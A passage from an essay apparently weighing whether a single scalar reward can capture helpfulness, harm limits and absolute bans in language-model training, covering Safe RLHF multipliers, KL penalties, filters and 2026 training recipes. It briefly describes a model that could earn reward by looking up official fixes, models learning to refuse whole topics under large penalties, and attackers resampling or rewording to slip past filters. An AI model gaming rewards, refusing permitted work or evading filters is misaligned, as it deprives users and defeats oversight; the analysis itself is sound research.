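|---|---|---|
| LL | 2 | −1 |
| LR or RL | 1 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

LL on its own breaks the limit, so an even gamble between RL and RR, which averages 0.5 on both rewards, is better. Suppose each of these options is mixed half and half with RR. LL mixed with RR averages 1 on r₁ and exactly 0 on r₂, so it meets the limit. The gamble mixed with RR also meets the limit but averages only 0.25 on r₁, so the mixture with LL is now better. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

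The same payoffs break continuity. RL is better than RR, and both are better than LL, which breaks the limit. Any gamble between RL and LL with even a tiny chance of LL averages below 0 on r₂, so it is worse than RR. With no chance of LL the gamble is simply RL, which is better than RR. No gamble is exactly as good as RR. (Bowling and colleagues use other histories here and call RR infeasible, which must be a slip, because their independence example only works if RR is feasible.)

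They reply that such constrained goals fall outside what they mean by goals and purposes, so the reward hypothesis never covered them. This is consistent, but it saves the hypothesis by excluding goals that people state all the time. A factory with a cap on total emissions may run a dirty process only if its other processes are clean enough. Its managers can reasonably prefer the dirty process in one mix and reject it in another.

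However, many limits are convenient substitutes for a smoother preference. Few developers believe that 9.9% compliance is fine and 10.1% is intolerable. If their dislike of harm actually grows gradually, the limit misstates it, and the broken axioms reflect the limit more than their goals. This doesn't apply to a legal cap or a promise to a regulator, where the limit itself matters.

### What the KL penalty changes

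Szepesvári's ties disappear in much language-model training because of the KL penalty. In the example, with p₀ as the reference model's probability of complying, the optimal policy satisfies

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × exp((1 − λ)/β).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model complies half the time. A multiplier of 1 leaves compliance at 50%, 1.1 lowers it to 27%, and 1.22 gives the 10% the developer wanted. The penalty curves the objective, giving it a single peak that moves smoothly as the multiplier changes.

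*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any number of prompts and responses, provided some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit. For each λ, the best policy is the KL-penalized optimum given earlier, with r − λc as the reward, and its average cost never rises as λ rises. A program can therefore find the right λ by binary search, raising it if the estimated average cost is over the limit and lowering it if the estimate is under. If the limit binds, the search ends at the λ for which the average cost equals the limit. Chittepu and colleagues call this λ a shadow price, the economists' term for what a little more of a scarce resource would be worth.

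The fixed-weights claim is therefore true for a limit on average harm in single-turn training with a KL penalty. This supports the defenders of scalar reward, because once the scores, prompts and reference model are given, the limit alone determines the weight on harm.

The multiplier is correct only under those assumptions. If the reference model complies 90% of the time instead of 50%, a multiplier of 1.22 leaves compliance at 50%, five times the limit, and the developer needs 1.44. Changing β or the mix of prompts also changes the required multiplier. The developer knows the limit in advance but has to compute the multiplier, and must recompute it whenever any of these inputs changes.

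Chittepu and colleagues tested the method without retraining any models. They had a model write several responses to each prompt and picked the one with the highest r − λc, estimating λ from a small set of calibration prompts. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the estimate was 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit on average cost, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The method had the best trade-off among those that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF, an older method that trains the model, did better. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the estimate can be off if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts.

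### Letting the price move during training

A training program usually can't solve for the best policy at each price, so it adjusts the price as it goes. The best-known recipe is from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, a paper from Peking University. They asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately and trained a reward model on the first set of judgements and a cost model on the second. Positive costs mean harmful and negative ones harmless. Training then repeats these steps:

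1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the two models score each answer.
2. The program updates a running average of the costs and subtracts the limit. Call the result J.
3. It changes the multiplier by the rule ln λ_new = ln λ + αλJ, where α sets the speed. The multiplier rises while average harm is over the limit and falls while it is under.
4. It updates the model with PPO on (r − λc)/(1 + λ), less a KL penalty. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing with the multiplier.

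A simpler rule shows how this settles in the example with the even reference model. The rule starts λ at 1 and, after each round, adds 0.3 times the amount by which compliance exceeds 10%. If the model reaches its optimum in every round, compliance falls from 50% to 23%, 17% and 14%, then slowly approaches 10% as λ approaches 1.22.

Without the KL penalty, the same rule never settles. Whenever λ is below 1, the model always complies and λ rises by 0.27. Whenever λ is above 1, the model always refuses and λ falls by 0.03. Over a long run, the model complies in 10% of rounds, but no single version of it complies 10% of the time, and the developer has to release one version.

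Szepesvári found the same swings in a small simulation. His remedy is to adjust the multiplier faster than the policy, so that it reacts before the policy reaches an extreme. The policy converged with step sizes chosen this way but kept swinging when the speeds were reversed. He says that nearly all the papers he knew used the reversed order, and that he had not seen a complete proof for his own.

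Dai and colleagues ran three rounds on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier can't explain the whole drop, because each round also added new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had designed to make the model give harmful answers.

Safe RLHF also compares its method with fixed weights, rewarding r − νc with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than Safe RLHF's. This doesn't rule out fixed weights, because in theory some constant has the same optimum as the moving multiplier. The right constant may lie between the values tested, for example between 2 and 5. Or the moving multiplier may have helped during training, since no real run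 reaches its optimum. Either way, the experiment shows that a good constant is hard to guess, which is a practical reason to have a program search for it.

Later work has focused on convergence guarantees. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts from the same Lagrangian with a KL penalty but learns from ranked pairs to avoid training three models. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) treats updating the multipliers step by step and calculating them once as two cases of one algorithm, and studies the convergence of the last model rather than of an average over the run. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for interactions that continue indefinitely, whereas Safe RLHF covers only single turns.

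*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a ceiling on the multiplier. This is convenient, but a ceiling that is too low can leave the limit unmet. In the example with the 90% reference model, λ must reach 1.44, so a ceiling of 1.3 would leave compliance at 31%.

### A fixed penalty with a kink

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, return to a fixed weight but change what it multiplies. They maximize

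E[r] − λ max(E[c] − d, 0),

so the penalty applies only while average harm is over the limit. In the example this works even without a KL penalty. Below 10%, more compliance adds reward at no charge, and above 10%, each further point costs more than it earns. Any λ above 1 therefore gives exactly 10%. With the KL penalty, any λ of at least 1.44 works for both reference models, so the developer no longer has to find a precise price.

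The objective is a single number with a fixed weight, but it is neither a fixed weighted sum nor an expected reward. Whether a harmful answer is penalized depends on how the model behaves everywhere else, so no grader could score that answer in isolation. This is the earlier distinction between merging scores before averaging and merging them after.

Pandit and colleagues prove that a weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the average within ε of the limit, where R_max is the largest possible reward. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the proof requires twice that weight. Their claim that harmlessness is "non-negotiable" under this objective overstates the theorem, which concerns only the average, and they acknowledge that they don't enforce safety for each response. Human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, but Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the cost model,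 so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

Their reason for replacing it matters for any method that assigns harm a numerical penalty. One test response warned a user that social engineering is dangerous and unethical and told them not to attempt it. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this refusal as unsafe, apparently because of the alarming words in it, so even an optimizer with a perfect multiplier would have pushed the model away from a good refusal.

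### Averages, prompts and single answers

Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint as c ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. They replaced it with a limit on the average of c because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that their method, Safe RLHF, gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit.

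When a safety limit applies to the average harm score, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation" and illustrates it with two responses that score −10 and 5, where a positive score means harmful. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 although one of its two answers is harmful. Refusals can have the same effect. If a stern refusal of a harmless question scores −10, it offsets two harmful answers that score 5 each, and users get both a needless refusal and harmful answers.

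To see whether this happens in training, Peng and colleagues took a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit didn't make it safer. They then used max(c, 0) as the cost of each response, so that very safe answers couldn't offset unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe answers fell.

Their fix helps defenders of scalar reward, because r − λ max(c, 0) is an ordinary function of prompt and response. In this respect, a limit on every answer is easier to write as a reward than a limit on the average.

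Between the two lies a limit on how often the model may comply with each prompt. Suppose two requests are equally common, and the reference model complies with the first 50% of the time and with the second 90% of the time, with β still at 0.1:

| Rule | Multiplier | Compliance with the first request | Compliance with the second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on average | 1.37 for both | 2% | 18% |
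| 10% for each | 1.22 and 1.44 | 10% | 10% |

A single multiplier can meet the average limit, but getting 10% on both requests requires a separate multiplier for each. The fixed-weights claim therefore fails for limits on each prompt, but the single-function claim still holds because a reward can use a multiplier λ(x) that depends on the prompt. Someone still has to compute λ(x) for unseen prompts. One way is to train a neural network to predict multipliers from the situation, as in a robotics paper that Szepesvári mentions.

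These limits don't apply while the model is still learning. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that runs during training to meet the harm limits, including the slightly altered copies that the program tests to gather feedback. This matters most if real people see the answers.

### Prohibitions

Some rules have no acceptable rate of violation. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains a short list of hard constraints, such as never giving serious help to anyone trying to build weapons capable of mass casualties. It tells Claude to treat these as boundaries on what it may do, and not to weigh them against the benefits of an answer. The constraints restrict Claude's own actions and don't oblige it to prevent such harm by every available means, so Claude can always satisfy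 all of them at once by refusing.

In a reward, an absolute ban becomes a penalty K for the forbidden answer. In the example, complying earns 1 − K and refusing earns 0, so without a KL penalty, any K above 1 makes constant refusal the only optimum. With a KL penalty, the odds of complying are the reference model's odds times exp((1 − K)/β), and no finite K makes that zero. The KL penalty therefore lets a fixed reward penalty enforce a limit on the average, but prevents any finite one from enforcing an absolute ban.

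| Penalty for complying | Reference model complies 50% of the time | Reference model complies 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 1 in 150 | about 1 in 17 |
| 2 | about 1 in 22,000 | about 1 in 2,400 |
| 3 | about 1 in 490 million | about 1 in 54 million |

Some published rewards penalize forbidden answers even less. The safe-completions reward, which is a product, scores a forbidden answer 0 at worst, the same as a useless but harmless one.

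Strictly speaking, the single-function claim fails for absolute bans in KL-penalized training, unless rewards can be minus infinity. But this is a weak argument against scalar reward, because a vector of rewards would have the same problem. Language models give every token a nonzero probability, so no training method can by itself reduce the probability of a forbidden text to exactly zero.

Removing an option does bring its probability to zero. A program can block certain tokens while the model writes and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This works for a malformed command or a banned word, but no list of tokens captures the idea of a weapon recipe. Developers can also place a filter outside the model to check each answer and stop those it classes as forbidden. Szepesvári describes such safety filters as a classical approach in control. The filter changes actions before they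 take effect, so the learner can treat it as part of the environment and simply maximize reward.

Being more helpful doesn't make a forbidden answer more likely to get through a filter. Whoever set the filter's strictness did face a trade-off, since a stricter filter also blocks more harmless answers, but that trade-off isn't reconsidered for each request. Filters also complicate the argument from the single number, because part of the finished product's good behaviour then comes from a component that wasn't trained on the reward.

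### Whether a large penalty is good enough

Defenders of scalar reward can use the table to argue that the probability of the forbidden answer doesn't need to be exactly zero. With β at 0.1, each additional 0.23 of penalty makes that answer ten times rarer. A rate of 1 in 490 million is safer than most things people rely on, and in theory it requires a penalty only three times the reward for complying.

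This convincingly answers the argument from principle, but in practice the table is too optimistic because it describes an optimum that training may not reach. A program can penalize only the answers the model writes during training. Once the forbidden answer is down to 1 in 22,000, a run that samples 20,000 responses to such requests will see it about once, so raising the penalty provides almost no additional training signal. The penalty also does nothing about requests in a form that training never covered, or forbidden answers that the grader mistakes for harmless ones.

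A large penalty also makes the model avoid answers that nobody wanted to forbid. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of good answers on some medical topic, and the model can't predict which. If a good answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0, and the penalty is 3, answering earns 0.94 on average, so the model answers. If the penalty is 100, answering earns −1 on average, and the model learns to refuse the whole topic. In general, with a penalty of K, refusing earns more than answering when the chance of a flag exceeds 1/K.

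How rare forbidden answers need to be also depends on who is asking. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts, an ordinary user will probably never see it. Someone who wants it and can send the request 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it. A filter that stops 99% of forbidden answers would reduce that chance to about 1% if it misses answers at random. But a determined attacker will look for the wordings it misses.

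## Check what published recipes optimize and what they leave outside the reward

Developers can also restrict what a model can do during training. When Nvidia trained a model to repair software, the reward was 1 if the model's fix passed a set of hidden tests and 0 if it failed. The model could have earned that reward by looking up the official fix in the project's later history. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the developers deleted this history from the model's copy of the project and blocked the commands that could download it again.

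Technical reports describe many decisions made outside the reward. These matter here because, according to the final-scalarization argument, the merged reward accounts for whatever the finished model does well.

### Nine recipes

A common plan in 2026 has three steps. Developers first train a pretrained model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then use reinforcement learning to turn copies of it into specialists, each with rewards for its own field. Finally, they train one student model to imitate all the specialists.

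Xiaomi followed this plan, with teachers for fields such as mathematics, coding, search and safety (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). DeepSeek used more than ten teachers (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), as did Nvidia for Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist teachers, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes four. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers merged the specialists' parameters instead.

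In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu instead put one model through several stages of reinforcement learning, then used saved versions from earlier stages as teachers to restore skills that later stages had eroded. Two other Nvidia recipes, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), rely on successive stages of reinforcement learning.

| Recipe | Signals or specialists | How the developers combine them | What varies | Reward in the combining or final stage? |
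|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Automatic checks, rubric scores, length penalties | Distillation from more than ten teachers; no formula for merging the rewards | Teacher by task, length penalty by reasoning mode | No |
| *GLM-5* | Right-or-wrong results, rules, two kinds of reward model | A blend with no stated formula, then distillation | Judge by field, signals by stage | No |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Answer checks, software tests, rubric scores | Distillation plus a weighted reward term | Teacher by field | Yes |
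| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Task results, a judge's overall score, a reward for abstaining | Joint reinforcement learning, then two rounds of distillation | Teacher by field, abstention reward over time | No |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Task results, software tests, human preferences | Joint reinforcement learning, then two separate stages | Signals by stage | Yes |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* | A preference judge that penalizes long reasoning, task results | Separate stages of reinforcement learning | Signals by stage | Yes |
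| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | Twelve specialists | Distillation | One teacher per prompt | No |
| *Micius-Flash* | Four specialists | Distillation | One teacher per task category | No |
| *K2-Horizon* | Specialists in five fields | Merged parameters, then fine-tuning | Specialist by field | No |

None of the nine recipes uses one fixed weighted sum of all its signals throughout training. In each, the kind of task or the stage of training determines which signals count. Seven combine or distil finished models, and six of those use no task reward in that step. The seventh, Xiaomi's, adds the ordinary reward-based advantage, multiplied by a constant α, to the teacher's signal. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey, reports that the later MiMo-V2.5 does the same, so that no single teacher limits how good the student can become.

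These counts don't represent the whole industry, since three of the nine recipes come from Nvidia and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A recipe may also use a fixed weighted sum within a single stage or specialist. For instance, Zhipu blends three types of reward in its general training, but describes the blend without giving weights. It calls correctness a "prerequisite" for all other optimization, which could mean that correctness acts as a gate, that it has a large weight, or only that Zhipu works on it first.

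Research projects publish their formulas more readily, and there the weighted sum is common. Liu and colleagues describe adding up all the rewards as the usual approach, and Liang and colleagues call the weighted scalar the dominant workaround. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, the reward is

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search.

This is about as simple as a fixed weighted sum gets, but its largest term is itself a weighted average, with criteria and weights that change with each question. *PrismaCoder* (2026) uses a gate instead. A program that fails to run gets 0, and only working programs get a rubric score.

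Liang and colleagues also compared a sum of rewards with a product on science questions, using three small models. The product scored higher overall on the first model (44.4 to 41.4), but the sum scored higher on the other two (63.2 to 54.3 and 68.7 to 67.6). So a rule that can express more preferences doesn't always train a better model.

### Why developers train specialists separately

DeepSeek's previous recipe had a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, which V4 replaced entirely with distillation. DeepSeek says this avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed training or merged parameters. Xiaomi describes a "see-saw", in which improving one skill makes another worse. As Nvidia added training environments, each field supplied so few examples to a batch that its signal became diluted.

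Not everyone found mixing harmful. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports steady gains on many tests from training on all tasks at once, and *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that the joint stage helped prevent regressions. Nemotron 3 Ultra's training kept a joint stage and followed it with distillation. K2-Horizon relies on merged parameters, the method DeepSeek warns about.

Distillation doesn't preserve everything either. Xiaomi's student model fell short of the best teacher on four of twelve tests, although Xiaomi claims that its method keeps the strongest teacher's performance in all fields. The largest gap was on BrowseComp, a test of web research, where the teacher scored 51.7 and the student 45.4. *MOPD* (2026), a paper about the same method, makes the weaker claim that the student matches or exceeds its teachers on most benchmarks.

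All this gives critics of scalar reward some evidence that merging objectives has drawbacks, but it mostly concerns conflicts between tasks. Mathematics and web research compete for the model's parameters and for places in a training batch. They seldom compete within one response, as helpfulness and safety do when a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Training a separate safety specialist doesn't remove the conflict within a response, because someone still has to decide which requests go to the specialist and how helpful it should be.

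### When each prompt has one teacher

DeepSeek's distillation loss is Σ wᵢ KL(π‖πᵢ), where each teacher's weight wᵢ is constant. If every teacher scored every response, this could amount to training on a fixed weighted sum of the teachers' rewards, as in the earlier two-teacher example. That would be good support for the fixed-weights claim.

DeepSeek instead appears to use one teacher per training example. It says the student learns from the expert relevant to the task, and its software sorts examples by teacher. Solar Open 2 and Micius-Flash explicitly assign each prompt or response to one teacher. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds the same idea in other recipes, and lists choosing the relevant teacher, setting its weight and handling conflicts as separate decisions.

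With one teacher per prompt, the weights matter much less. Suppose a mathematics teacher declines 10% of mathematics requests and a safety teacher declines 50% of safety requests. A student that can tell the two apart will learn to decline 10% and 50%, whatever the positive weights. If it can't tell them apart and they are equally common, it declines 25% of both at equal weights, and 15% with weights of 0.8 for mathematics and 0.2 for safety. So the weights mainly determine how a student with limited capacity divides its errors between fields.

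The direction of the imitation also matters less when each prompt has only one teacher, because a student that matches the teacher perfectly satisfies both objectives. Solar Open 2 minimizes the student's divergence from the teacher, and Micius-Flash minimizes the teacher's divergence from the student. With several teachers for the same prompt, the first method would multiply their policies and the second would average them.

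A defender of scalar reward may object that distillation still uses a reward, and both Xiaomi and Nvidia do describe the teacher's signal that way. For each token the student writes, it is

log π_teacher − log π_student,

which is positive when the teacher finds the token likelier than the student did.

Over whole responses, this amounts to the earlier trick of making any behaviour optimal by computing the reward from the behaviour itself. The trick is useful here because the developers already have a teacher to copy. But it doesn't explain why the teacher behaves well. To explain that, we have to look at the teachers' own training, where each specialist may have had different rewards.

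### Scores that nobody could write as a formula

Nvidia's recipe for chat combines many principles into one number. A language model judge compares two responses and, when the developers supply several principles, scores the responses on each before reaching an overall judgement. Only the overall scores enter the reward. The judge combines the principles without written weights. One can still call the result a function of the inputs, but nobody can inspect it to see how much one principle counts against another.

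DeepSeek still uses scalar reward, because its specialists learn by GRPO, which needs a number for every response. When it says it has dispensed with "conventional scalar-based reward models", which critics might take as a concession, it means it has replaced a separate reward model with a judge that reads a rubric and reasons before it scores. The model being trained acts as its own judge and learns to judge and to answer at the same time, so the same response can get a different score later in the run.

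Developers can also adjust rewards during training. Nvidia rewarded one teacher for abstaining when uncertain, and recalibrated that reward during training to balance accuracy against invented answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.3. The model does best by answering whenever it has more than a 30% chance of being right. If the developer raises the reward for abstaining to 0.5, the model should stop answering questions it has a 40% chance of getting right. A defender of fixed weights can reply that the changes were a search for a good constant, like the moving multiplier in Safe RLHF. That may be right, but Nvidia did not report a run that used the final value from the start.

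DeepSeek-V4 has three reasoning modes, and DeepSeek trained each with its own length penalty so that the same question could get a quick answer or a long investigation. No single fixed weight on brevity would work for all three modes, but a reward function that takes the selected mode as part of the prompt would. The separate penalties are therefore evidence against fixed weights, but not against the single-function claim.

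Even a reward that works as intended can miss what the developer measures. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on simulated tools, and its score on the public tasks of MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, rose from 48 to 56. With more training, the model kept covering a larger share of each task, but the official score, which depends on passing a threshold, stopped improving. Nvidia leaves open whether a longer run would have helped.

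Zhipu's reasoning stage omits the KL penalty to speed up learning, so earlier results that depend on that penalty don't apply to it. One such result is the guarantee that a suitable weight on harm can hold average harm at a limit. This stage has no such limit to enforce, because its reward depends only on whether answers are correct, but the omission shows how far a real recipe can depart from the objective the theory assumes.

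### What the models know before any reward

Even if every one of these developers had used a fixed weighted sum, that would not settle the abilities claim, which is about where intelligence comes from. Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose reward in Go was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With only that reward, it discovered new openings and learned to balance influence against territory and to play safe when ahead. Earlier researchers had treated such skills as separate problems and struggled to combine them.

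"Reward is enough" also argues that supervised learning from human data cannot be enough for general intelligence, since an agent may have to pursue goals and act in environments for which no human examples exist. Language models complicate this view because much of what they can do comes from predicting human text, and researchers can measure those abilities before any training with rewards.

DeepSeek tested its models straight after pretraining. The largest V4 model scored 73.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 55.2% on a test of short factual questions, where its predecessor had scored 28.3%. Xiaomi's base model scored 73.2% on MMLU-Pro. The fine-tuned student scored 84.7% before distillation and 84.9% after it, and none of the specialists did better than the student already had. (The tests of the base and finished models use different prompts, so the gap between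 73.2% and 84.7% partly reflects how the examiners asked.)

Silver and colleagues allow for knowledge that comes before experience, since a newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. They call such knowledge innate, accept that an agent cannot acquire it from its own experience, and expect it to be limited by the agent's capacity and the difficulty of building it in. A language model begins reinforcement learning with far more prior knowledge than a newborn gazelle has.

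This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because maximizing reward could be enough to produce an ability even if another method also produces it. But a model that learned chemistry from textbooks is poor evidence that a model could learn chemistry from reward. Calling accurate next-word prediction a reward doesn't solve this, because a reward chosen to induce imitation of human text is the kind of special-purpose objective that "Reward Is Enough" wanted to do without.

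### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known attempt to skip human examples after pretraining is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight, so a fixed weighted sum was enough to combine them in this case.

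On AIME problems, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to more than 70%, and its answers grew longer during training. The developers rewarded correct answers, but the model also began to check its work and try other approaches, which the reward did not cover. This is much closer to the pebble collector than a score for helpfulness is. The model's answers also mixed languages and were hard to read. For the released DeepSeek-R1, the developers added fine-tuning on examples and a reward for keeping to one language.

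Unlike AlphaZero, which started from random play, R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. Pretraining supplies the first correct answers, which the reward can then make more common. Those first answers are necessary because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response is wrong. If a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly per attempt, 81% of groups of 16 will contain at least one correct answer. With a 0.1% chance, fewer than 2% of groups will, and the model will learn very slowly.

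### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* whether the reward does anything more. They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given hundreds. On one mathematics test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the base version solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts.

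To see how this can happen, suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% but lowers it on another from 2% to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly make a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, while imitating a stronger model can add new ones.

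One reply is that a base model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, since mathematics answers are often short numbers. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models then kept their lead. Another reply is that most training runs are too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on varied tasks. It could solve some problems, especially logic puzzles, that its base model could not solve in any number of attempts they tried.

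Both replies weaken the general claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing, but they don't show that it adds much in a typical run. Whether an ability is new is also partly a matter of degree, because a base model that would find a solution once in a billion attempts can reach it in theory but never will in practice.

Nvidia's scores for Nemotron 3 Ultra suggest that the answer depends on the task:

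| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After joint reinforcement learning | After distillation | Specialist teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics (IMOAnswerBench) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 |
| Contest programming (LiveCodeBench) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| Difficult academic questions (HLE) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |
| Customer service with tools (TauBench Telecom) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
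| Avoiding invented answers (OmniScience) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |

The joint stage of reinforcement learning added 27 points on customer service and more than 41 on avoiding invented answers. It made no clear difference in mathematics, because the model was already good after fine-tuning. These results come from single runs of one model, but they fit the view that reward matters most for how a model acts and when it should hold back.

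The distillation results agree with Yue and colleagues on one point. The teacher led the student by 6.5 points on the academic questions, and two rounds of distillation recovered only about a sixth of that gap. Nvidia thinks this is because the teacher had studied solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro that the student had never seen. The student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores them, so reasoning that the student almost never tries gets almost no feedback. On office tasks, distillation raised the student's score from 28.9 to 46.7 when the student first trained briefly by imitation on the teacher's kind of data, but only to 35.3 without that preparation. On the academic questions, the same preparation made almost no difference. Nvidia did not test its explanation directly, but the explanation would also apply to reinforcement learning, which learns from the model's own attempts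 too.

The best 2026 evidence for "reward is enough" comes from Xiaomi. It trained a model on roughly 120,000 software environments, rewarding it for passing tests, and the model improved in mathematics and general reasoning as well as in coding. This fits Silver and colleagues' prediction that pursuing one goal also improves abilities the reward doesn't specify. But the training started from a fine-tuned model, so some of the improvement may be existing skill that long training made easier to use.

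Even supervised fine-tuning no longer gives a clean comparison, because much of its data comes from models that learned from rewards. Nvidia's fine-tuning for contest programming used about 3.5 million worked solutions written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Xiaomi's examples came from its own specialized models, and Zhipu improved its examples by using reinforcement-trained expert models and filtering out failures. Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 85.1 in mathematics before its own reinforcement learning begins, but part of that ability may come from rewards in another developer's training run. Nobody has published an analysis that separates that part from the rest, and Silver and colleagues' argument was about human data, not data generated by other models.

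### Rewards that change with the user

Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), arguing that progress from human data is slowing and that agents will have to learn mostly from their own interactions with the world. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

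Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from grounded signals, meaning measured consequences such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, instead of a person's opinion of a proposed action. Because there are many such signals, they suggest selecting among them with a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs one scalar reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user's feedback then adjusts the network, so that the agent maximizes the grounded signals while the system as a whole optimizes for the user's satisfaction.

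In an invented example, the network starts with a weight of 0.7 on steps and 0.3 on sleep. An agent that recommends late-night runs raises the steps score by 0.3 and lowers the sleep score by 0.3, which raises the combined reward by 0.12. When the user complains of being tired, the network swaps the weights, and the same advice then lowers the combined reward by 0.12.

This proposal keeps the reward scalar but lets the reward function change. Treating all past feedback as part of the input would make the function fixed again, but it would then have to specify in advance how each possible complaint changes the weights, which Silver and Sutton leave for the network to learn. The result is close to what Vamplew and colleagues asked for, with several separate signals and a changeable rule for trading them off. The main difference is that their agent would itself see the separate signals as rewards.

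## Check how trained models choose when principles conflict

We have to look at a model's choices to see what it learned, because the training recipe only shows what developers rewarded. If we know how two responses score on each signal, the model's choice between them limits how it could be weighting the signals.

### The reversal test

Suppose a user asks about the safe dose of a medicine, and the model can answer in two ways. Response P scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety. Response Q scores 0.5 and 0.7. P leads by 0.3 on helpfulness and Q by 0.2 on safety, so a weighted sum favours P if safety has less than 1.5 times the weight of helpfulness, and Q if it has more.

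Now suppose the model gives P on a service for nurses and Q on an app for teenagers. Choosing P implies a ratio below 1.5 and choosing Q implies a ratio above it, so no fixed weights fit both choices. A reward function that takes the prompt as input can fit both, for example with a ratio of 1 for nurses and 2 for teenagers. A reversal like this therefore counts against fixed weights but not against the single-function claim.

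A model with fixed weights can still appear to reverse if the scores are wrong. For example, the same answer may be less safe for a teenager than for a nurse. If P's true safety score on the app is 0.3, equal weights favour P for nurses (1.3 to 1.2) and Q for teenagers (1.2 to 1.1). Random grading errors can have the same effect.

Sampling also produces false reversals. If a model gives P 60% of the time in both settings and is sampled once in each, its two responses will differ 48% of the time. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for this randomness with a choice rule that makes better options more likely but not certain, and with occasional lapses in which the model picks at random. With only two options, neither kind of randomness makes the less preferred one the majority choice, so the test should compare majorities over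 many samples.

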